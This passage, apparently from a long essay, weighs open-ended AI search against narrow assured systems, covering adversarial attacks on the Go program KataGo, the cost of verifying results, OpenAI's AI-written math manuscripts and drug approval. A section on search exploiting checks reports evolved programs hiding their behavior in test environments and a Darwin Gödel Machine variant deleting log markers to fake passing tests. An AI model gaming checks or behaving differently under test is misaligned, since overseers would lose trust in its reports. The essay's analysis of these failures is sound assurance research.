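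The transformer result makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. If they are right, the training process that Hughes and colleagues regard as open-ended left a weakness that a beginner can see.

More recent work has not solved the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both kinds of network and cut the original adversary's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. But they tested 24 openings against that adversary and did not train a new one, and new adversaries had defeated the earlier defenses. Tseng and colleagues had hoped that training against a population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning*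 (2026) reports that two such methods made agents for the video game Street Fighter somewhat more robust, but human players could still beat them fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

Narrowness gives assessors a fixed system and a clear requirement, but assurance also requires evidence that the system meets the requirement in situations that testing rarely reaches. KataGo had been in use since 2019, including by professionals, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

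I think the experiments count most heavily against narrow systems for network defense, where, as in Go, an opponent searches for weak spots. They count much less against narrow systems for reactor control, where the plasma is not an adversary and an independent monitor can also limit the damage.

### Unforeseen conditions

Advocates of open-endedness can reply that a narrow system is helpless in situations its designers did not plan for. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) gives them some support. In small poker games and several other environments, agents trained by self-play did badly when an attacker removed selected actions, and longer training did not restore their performance. In one family of poker games, well-chosen removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531. A jammed rudder also removes some of a flight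 controller's actions, but usually by accident rather than attack.

But an open-ended agent's first attempts to deal with the emergency would be experiments with passengers on board. If a system can stop or hand over to a simpler controller, that is usually better. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its controller needs training on many unusual failures beforehand.

Open-ended search can help with that practice offline. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method for finding situations where a trained agent fails. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of a single best one, and unlike the Go attacks, it does not need to train an attacker. Engineers could run such a search in a simulator, train a narrow controller on the failures it finds, and then freeze and assess the controller. Drexler also holds that open-ended learning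 can develop skills for bounded tasks, though he warns that learning about the world as humans do brings its own risks. The search can find only failures the simulator can represent, so it will miss some.

### Opponents who adapt

The case for open-endedness is stronger when the surprises come from an opponent. Tseng and colleagues suggest that one possible defense is to update the Go program while attackers are still learning to exploit it. The program would then be learning in service, so fixing a narrow system's weakness might bring back the difficulty of assessing a system that keeps changing.

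A system can adapt to some extent without being open-ended. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker agent that uses the record of earlier hands to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In two simplified forms of poker, it won significantly more against flawed, hand-written opponents and stayed competitive against near-perfect ones. Such an agent can adjust to its opponent while its parameters stay frozen, and assessors can test it against many sorts of opponent in advance. But poker has fixed rules, whereas an intruder in a computer system may use a software flaw that nobody knew existed. Attackers can also mistrain a defensive system that learns from them, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

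### The cost of refusing general systems

Another reply is that anyone who insists on narrow systems will lose to competitors who don't. Bengio and colleagues observe that leading AI companies are concentrating on generalist agents, and worry that competitive pressure makes developers less careful. Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. That may be too optimistic, since an agent that needs no supervision would obviously be useful to someone who wants to make money with very little of it.

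Still, what companies build is poor evidence of what a reactor needs. A plant that refuses an open-ended controller may lose a little efficiency, and its regulator can impose the same rule on every other plant. Refusing one is a much greater disadvantage in war, fast trading and network defense, where a rival can exploit each hour of delay and a slow but well-assured system can be the more dangerous choice.

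### A test for one application

Take the defense of a hospital's computer network. The hospital could use a frozen defender and replace it whenever a vetted update is ready, or it could use an agent that keeps inventing new defenses in service. Suppose $n$ new kinds of attack appear each year, and each hour without an answer to one costs the hospital an average loss $L$. Let $D_v$ be the delay before a vetted update arrives and $D_s$ the delay before the agent finds its own answer. If $H$ is the yearly harm from the agent's own mistakes, such as cutting doctors off from patient records, then the agent is worth having only if

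$$nL(D_v-D_s)>H.$$

If there are 12 new attacks a year, and the agent responds to each in one hour while a vetted update takes 48, the agent cuts exposure by 564 hours a year. If each hour of exposure leads to an average of 0.01 days without records, the agent prevents about 5.6 such days a year. It reduces disruption overall only if its own mistakes cause less disruption than those 5.6 days would have.

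Hospitals could estimate the number of attacks and the delays from their own logs. To compare the defenders, they would need a copy of the network and teams of attackers who are free to train against each one, because the Go experiments show that a good record against old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. The trial should count the harm each defender causes as well as the attacks it misses, and it should include a frozen defender trained offline against attacks invented by an open-ended search. If that defender withstands new attackers for the two days that an update takes, the hospital does not need an open-ended agent in service. The hospital does need one if the frozen defender is beaten within an hour and disconnecting the network from the outside would itself endanger patients.

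## When checking a new result is as hard as producing it

Propose-and-vet works only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one with the time and resources they have. Some artifacts can be checked in a fraction of a second. Others take longer to check than they took to produce, and there are a few that nobody knows how to check.

### What each check costs and what it leaves out

A factorization is very easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. Nobody knows how to factor a well-chosen thousand-digit number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, yet the computer can still multiply the factors almost instantly. That multiplication checks almost everything about the result except whether it is useful.

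A formal proof in a language such as Lean is longer but still easy to check, because a program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The program can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

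Checking a program against a full specification can take much more work than writing it. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years, while proving that it matched its specification took about 20, including developing tools. The proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

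A program meant to "make shift handovers safer" has no specification that anyone could prove it meets. Its buyers can test the situations they think of, but then they have to try it out and watch what happens. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that AI agents now produce code, tests and explanations faster than reviewers can absorb them. If one agent writes all three, it may repeat the same misunderstanding of the request in each.

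Testing a scientific claim may take far more work than coming up with it, because the evidence has to come from the world. Claims about drugs and materials, for example, need physical trials. Even a correct claim may not be new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that the model had found in existing papers. Checking the proofs would not have revealed that the solutions were already published.

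A trained policy, such as a Go program, is even harder to check. Finding a way to beat KataGo took much less compute than training it, but a failed attack would have shown only that one attacker found no weakness.

Assessors of a successor AI, one designed by an earlier AI, must judge a policy that will produce its own artifacts for tasks nobody has set yet. The successor might also behave differently during a test. Dykstra warns that the system being assessed may do part of the analysis. The effort this check would take is hard to estimate because nobody has worked out what would count as passing.

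### What complexity theory allows

Factorizations belong to a class of problems called NP, in which every correct "yes" comes with a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Formally, $L$ is in NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a checking program $V$ such that

$$x\in L \iff \exists w,\ |w|\le p(|x|):\ V(x,w)=1.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $w$ is the certificate, and the running time of the checker $V$ grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of $x$. If the question is whether a van can visit 80 addresses in under 500 kilometers, the certificate is a route, and the checker adds up the distances. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

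The size of the gap between solving and checking is also in question. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve one such problem. If the disproof is correct, solving can be faster than most experts thought, though it may still be much slower than checking.

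However, problems in NP are guaranteed to have short, easily checked proofs only for "yes" answers. A route under 500 kilometers proves that such a route exists, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove that none exists. Many safety claims are negative in this way, such as the claim that no input will ever make a controller cut the power.

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for arbitrary programs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a patient's record. We could then take any program $Q$ and write a new program that runs $Q$ in a sealed simulation and deletes a record if $Q$ finishes. We could tell from the checker's answer whether $Q$ finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every $Q$. Similar reasoning applies to any behavior that some programs have and others lack. An automatic checker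 for all programs must sometimes pass a bad program, reject a good one or give no answer. A cautious assessor can insist on never passing a bad program, but will then have to turn away some good ones.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people who think checking a solution is easier than producing one get their intuition from the complexity class NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence about problems in general. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

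Others disagree, particularly those who work on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge alone. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that, for most tasks, evaluating work is easier than producing it. People can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and a reviewer can judge a paper in much less time than the research took. If this also holds for AI safety research, people could hand that research to AI and judge the results.

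Wentworth is right that no general law makes checking easier than producing. In his example, the producer chooses which program to write, while the checker has to decide whether any program it is given will halt. An assessor of an open-ended search is in the same position as the checker. But someone who writes a program that halts usually knows why it halts, for example because it counts down from ten. The assessor's job becomes much easier if they may refuse any program that comes without such an explanation.

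Leike is right that checking is easier than producing for many everyday tasks, but his examples are less reassuring for safety. A buyer can see that a phone has a bright screen, but not that its battery will catch fire after a year. Phone makers also have reputations to protect, and they can't try a million designs on the same buyer until she accepts a faulty one.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, supports both. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that an OpenAI model took about 88 hours to find a solution to a famous problem about these equations, and that formalizing and verifying it took 17 hours, about a fifth as long.

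But the formal check does not cover the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the two can come apart. A user gave a chatbot a wrong proof that

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0 \quad\text{for } x\ge -1,$$

which relied on the false factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The chatbot returned a Lean proof that used the correct one, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have believed the wrong proof.

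The same thing happened on a larger scale with Navier–Stokes. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the matching Lean result needs five and so proves less than the paper claims. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating ordinary mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the code, but anyone who wants to build on the paper's argument still has to check the paper.

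A formal proof may also establish less than its announcement suggested. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists mathematically. A committee of physicists released the Lean code first and held back the 1,147-page manuscript while it checked the work. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official prize problem explicitly excludes unless it comes with further properties. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that for this result the committee mainly checked that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. If the critic is right, the code could be free of errors and still not answer the question people cared about.

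### The arithmetic of false acceptance

Even a check that seems strict can let through mostly bad results if good ones are rare. Let $g$ be the share of candidates that are good and $f$ the share of bad candidates that pass. If every good candidate passes, then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{g}{g+(1-g)f}.$$

Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is good, and the check passes every good candidate and 1 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it accepts all 100 good ones and 999 of the 99,900 bad ones, so only about 9 percent of accepted candidates are good. For 99 percent of them to be good, the check could pass only about 1 bad candidate in 99,000. If "bad" means dangerous, even a 1 percent share of bad results among those accepted is far too high for a flight controller.

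A better generator helps too. If one candidate in five were good and a check passed 1 percent of the bad ones, about 96 percent of the accepted results would be good. One in five was roughly the success rate in First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems in mathematics from early 2026. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, and that two held up under expert review. The systems' confidence did not help identify those two. OpenAI, which tried the problems with an internal model, acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without experts.

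How much extra checks reduce false acceptance depends on whether they miss the same flaws. If two checks each pass 1 percent of bad candidates and their mistakes are unrelated, together they pass 1 in 10,000. In the example with 1 good candidate in 1,000, adding the second check would raise the share of good results from 9 to 91 percent, and a third would raise it to 99.9 percent. But checks often miss the same flaws. If 1 bad candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that none of the checks can detect, the share of good results cannot exceed about half, however many checks there are.

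AI reviewers seem to share blind spots. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that went through several rounds of review. After one repair, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found no errors. OSVerify, a separate AI checking tool, then found an error that broke the proof.

Self-review is probably less reliable than review by a separate verifier. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), AI workers that reviewed their own submissions rejected 3 out of 831. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the accepted records and rejected 20. Those 206 were not a random sample, so they don't establish the overall error rate.

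### Search that exploits the check

The calculation so far treats $f$ as fixed, but a search guided by the check can raise it. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is good and the search finds a trick that gets half of its bad candidates past the check, only about 0.2 percent of accepted results are good.

Even without any trick, picking the highest scorer favors candidates that the check has overrated. Suppose a candidate's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, both normally distributed around zero. Then

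$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s,$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. This is a fairly mild case, because better scores still mean better candidates on average. If a candidate exploits a fault in the check, its score can rise while its quality falls.

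Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected many examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, an automatic repair program had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output list was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another, the tests compared a program's output to a file of correct answers, and the evolved program deleted the file.

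In a study of self-copying programs, Charles Ofria tried to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the inputs used in the test environment, so they looked harmless there. When Ofria randomized the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test. None of this required intelligence or any intention to deceive, because the test removed only the programs it could detect.

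Recent systems do similar things. In a 2025 experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites its own code, researchers tried to stop the coding agent from falsely claiming to have run tests. Their scoring method looked for special markers in the agent's logs. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers without fixing the problem. The researchers noticed because they had a record of every change.

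Besides exploiting a fault, a search can fit its programs too closely to the tests it sees. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved programs on hidden tests, two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems. On one problem, one system lost heavily on the hidden tests while another gained 1,606 rating points, so the overfitting depended on the search as well as on the tests.

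### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took about three hours of computing time on ChatGPT Pro. People cannot referee manuscripts as fast as the model produces them.

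*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, roughly 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalization. The rest had no such check. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a formalization covers. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 of the families and labels 19 as having a formalized headline result, but warns that the label doesn't show that the files compile or cover everything the family claims.

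OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company also corrected 14 others. Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

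The withdrawals are a poor guide to how many errors remain, because they depend on where people have looked. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean verification, which were the majority.

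Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge the results it did publish. Suppose the model wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's internal review caught 99 percent of them. OpenAI would still have published 36 wrong results. The real number could be much lower, because the model may have reported failure on most of the problems it could not solve.

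*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify checked eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision and appear to be correct. Mathematicians can tolerate errors that leave the main conclusions intact, but an engineer who relies on one of the faulty intermediate results may not be able to.

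Fields outside mathematics usually have no equivalent of Lean. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), the researchers who rejected the Claude agents' two papers were unusually well placed to judge them because they had already worked on the same questions, but nobody has that advantage when a result is new to everyone.

### Making artifacts easier to check

One remedy is to make the producer prove that the result is acceptable, which leaves the checker less work. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The stranger sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The computer works out from the code what must be true for the policy to hold, and checks that the proof establishes it. If somebody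 alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program still obeys the policy. The check is the same whether a careful engineer or an evolutionary search produced the program. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the computer refuses any program without a valid proof.

Certifying algorithms apply the idea to individual answers. Each answer comes with a witness, some extra information that makes it easy to check. For example, a program that claims 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 can add that

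$$6=(-1)\cdot 84+3\cdot 30.$$

Since 6 divides both numbers, it is a common divisor. Any other common divisor must divide the right-hand side, and therefore 6, so none can be larger. A user can confirm the answer without trusting the program or knowing how it works. *Certifying algorithms* (2011), by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes many such methods.

These methods guarantee only what the policy or witness covers. A proof that a program reads only permitted memory does not show that the program does anything useful with the data. For a medical theory or a successor AI, nobody knows what a complete witness would contain.

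Designers can also restrict the search to forms that are easy to check, as FunSearch does by evolving only one function inside a fixed skeleton. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, have language models write proofs in a language such as Lean, because the models' unreliability limits their use in mathematics. But a restricted search can't produce anything that doesn't fit the form. This is a serious loss for an open-ended search, since its most valuable results may be ones that nobody anticipated when choosing the form. *Studying proof data with proof theory* mentions a subtler problem, which is that a collection that keeps only proofs that still work will favor short ones, because longer proofs are more likely to break.

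The remaining option is to have AI help with the check. The audits that corrected 11 of the 50 Annals statements show that this can work even after human review. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people spotted about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model.

In theory, AI systems that argue against each other could help much more. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, consider two AIs that argue before a judge and narrow their disagreement until she has only one small point to decide. If both argue as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes every problem in NP and also questions with no known short certificate, such as whether a player can force a win in certain board games. The result depends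 on the honest AI being able to find the flaw in a long, misleading argument. If it can't, the judge may side with the dishonest AI.

An AI checker also needs checking, especially if the search can learn what the checker accepts. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI-based guards should have simpler guards of their own, until the chain ends in a component that engineers can assure by conventional means. For a formal proof, the chain can end in Lean's small core program. Nobody has yet built a similar endpoint for checking a research paper or a trained policy.

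### How to tell whether the checkable set is growing

Open-ended discovery seems to be compatible with the required assurance in formal mathematics. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) says that the cost of formalization has collapsed. By 2 October 2026, the best AI prover had produced formal proofs for 40 of the 50 Annals theorems. People may not need to read all of this code. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites work by Kallel and El Louadi on another batch of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to audit were only a small part of the checked proof.

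But the number of checkable results can grow while the share that anyone has checked falls. When OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, its staff helped formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. In October the company published far more formalized results, but they were a minority of the total. Tracking this trend would require knowing how many results each large release contained, how many were formalized, and how many hours people spent checking them.

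Measuring cost and coverage is not enough, because a check can get cheaper by getting worse. A better test would plant known flaws in one kind of artifact, search for ways to get them past the check, and repeat this every year. The set of artifacts that can be checked reliably is growing if the same budget keeps false acceptances equally rare for more kinds of artifact, or for more novel ones. It is shrinking if reviewers need a larger budget each year to catch the same share of planted flaws. Planted flaws will not resemble every real one, so the results would somewhat overstate how well the check works.

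This test also becomes impractical for the artifacts that are hardest to check. To be 95 percent confident that a check passes no more than 1 bad candidate in 99,000, testers would have to run about 297,000 bad candidates through it and see none accepted. A computer can generate that many faulty formal proofs, but nobody could commission that many flawed research papers or successor AIs and have experts review them all.

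## How drugs and materials of unknown merit are approved

Nobody can work out from a molecule's structure everything it will do in a human body, so medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean. Regulators instead judge a new drug mainly by what happens to people in trials, first in a few people and then in more. US law requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, whether it came from a chemist, a fungus or a computer program. The law doesn't require an explanation of why the drug works. Pharmacologists still disagree about how acetaminophen relieves pain, although people have taken it for decades.

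Drug approval has therefore long tested propose-and-vet on products whose effects nobody could derive in advance. Engineers approve new alloys and nuclear fuels in a similar way, using test pieces instead of patients.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a drug in cells and animals, usually a rodent and one other species, to check for toxicity and estimate a safe starting dose. In the United States it then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object before anyone takes the drug. FDA is moving away from relying on animal tests. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports that a rule issued in September replaces many references to "animal" studies with "nonclinical" ones, a term that also covers computer models and tests on human cells. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections lead FDA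 to withdraw it. FDA accepts these non-animal methods for particular questions rather than for general use.

Researchers test a drug in people in three phases. In Phase 1, they study its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it, often in healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, they look for a suitable dose and the first signs of benefit in patients. In Phase 3, they compare the drug to a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

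| Stage | People in the trials | Length | Average cost per drug | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | $25 million | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | $59 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | $255 million | About 54% win approval |

The costs are averages that the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues calculated in 2016 from companies' confidential data. The success rates for the first two phases come from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, which also puts overall success at 8.1 percent. Together, these rates imply the 54 percent for phase 3 and the regulator's review combined. FDA's *Step 3* says that only 25 to 30 percent of drugs move on from phase 3, but doesn't say which years this covers. The 54 percent figure fits better with the 7.9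 percent overall success rate in *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*.

The trials take much longer in total than the table suggests, because companies need time to recruit patients, analyze results and raise money between phases. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. It also gives an older estimate of $2.6 billion for the average cost of an approved drug and a more recent one of $879 million. Cancer drugs do worse than most, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and a less than 5 percent chance of passing all three.

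More than nine in ten drugs that look promising enough to test in people never reach the market. Some fail for commercial reasons, but many turn out to be useless or harmful, even though experts expected them to work after years of laboratory research. Developers use such predictions to choose which drugs to test, but the predictions are too unreliable to replace the trials.

After FDA approves a drug, doctors and companies report suspected side effects, and the agency can require further studies, which typically involve several thousand patients. The agency can add a warning, restrict who may take the drug, or have it withdrawn.

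### Harms that trials missed

In March 2006 six healthy men in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large. Within hours all six men were critically ill with failing organs, although all survived. The trial exposed only six people to a danger that animal tests had missed. It could have exposed fewer, but the doctors started the infusions about ten minutes apart, too soon to learn anything from the first man before treating the sixth. European regulators later advised companies to leave enough time between the first volunteers' doses.

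Trials in people miss harms too, most obviously rare ones. If a side effect strikes one user in 10,000 and 3,000 people take the drug in trials, the chance of seeing even one case is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3000}\approx 26\%.$$

If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have the side effect.

A common harm can also escape notice if it looks like ordinary illness. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, went on sale in the US in 1999. A trial published the next year found more heart attacks among people taking it than among those taking naproxen, another painkiller. Merck, which made and sold Vioxx, argued that naproxen was protecting people's hearts. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a long placebo-controlled trial showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA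 scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the US.

Vioxx was an extreme case, but safety problems are often discovered after approval. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues looked at 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third were later withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new warning of the most serious kind, or made the subject of a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first of these actions was 4.2 years. Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn, so in most cases regulators thought the drug was still worth having.

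### Rentosertib

Drugs proposed by AI go through the same clinical trials as any others. Rentosertib is a drug from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. One AI system picked the protein TNIK as a target, and another generated molecules to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug. A phase 1 trial then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

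The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The trial randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and they continued their standard medication, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The main measure of lung function was forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. BiopharmaTrend reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters among patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group.

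These averages come from 18 and 17 patients respectively. The trial's paper in *Nature Medicine* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters for the change in the first group and −116.1 to 75.6 for the second. The intervals overlap, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety, so the result is encouraging but far from proof. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that progresses over years.

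AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in all four groups, including the placebo group. The events included liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium. Only 54 people took the drug, so the trial would probably have missed any side effect that affects fewer than one in a hundred.

Insilico gave the first patient in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib a dose on 9 September 2026. The company expects to enroll 320 patients and compare the drug to a placebo over 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The primary measure is how much forced vital capacity patients lose in a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The trial's lead investigator says in Insilico Medicine's (2026) announcement of the first dose that approval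 will take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if things go well. On that schedule, testing will have taken most of a decade, compared with 18 months to find the drug.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the most cited count of AI-discovered compounds that succeeded in clinical trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that in that count, 21 of the 24 compounds with phase 1 results succeeded, about 87 percent, as did four of the ten with phase 2 results.

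More recent data show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programs at small companies had a phase 1 success rate of 75 percent over the latest three years, well above the rate for other programs at similar companies. Phase 2 success rates were about the same for both groups, and too few AI-enabled programs had finished phase 3 to analyze. The set of AI-enabled programs was small, though IQVIA had checked that each used AI.

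*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on biology that AI does not yet predict better than people do. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* relays a less flattering explanation from Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI-derived programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Roland's account fits this to some extent, since the largest group of programs in the IQVIA analysis used AI to design molecules, typically for known targets. Separating the two explanations would require comparing AI-designed and conventional molecules for the same targets.

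The phase 2 comparison includes only ten compounds, too few to show whether AI has helped. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 74 percent. The historical rate is also unclear, with estimates of about 40 percent in some reviews and 29 percent in others.

Other programs have ended early. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* says that the developers of DSP-1181 dropped it after phase 1 even though it appeared safe. IntuitionLabs reports that the company Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) says that, as of October 2026, FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

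### FDA's draft on AI evidence

AI can also produce the evidence a regulator relies on, and this concerns the FDA more than where a molecule came from. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that supplies information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but explicitly excludes AI used to discover drugs.

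The draft sets out seven steps. The company defines the question, describes the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk of relying on the model. It then plans how to show that the model is credible for that role, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The company would need much better evidence for that model than for one whose answer somebody checks in another way.

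The guidance is nonbinding, and Roland described it as a draft in May 2026. I have found no final version since. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now in charge of AI across the agency. In November FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority, which suggests it doesn't yet consider the framework finished.

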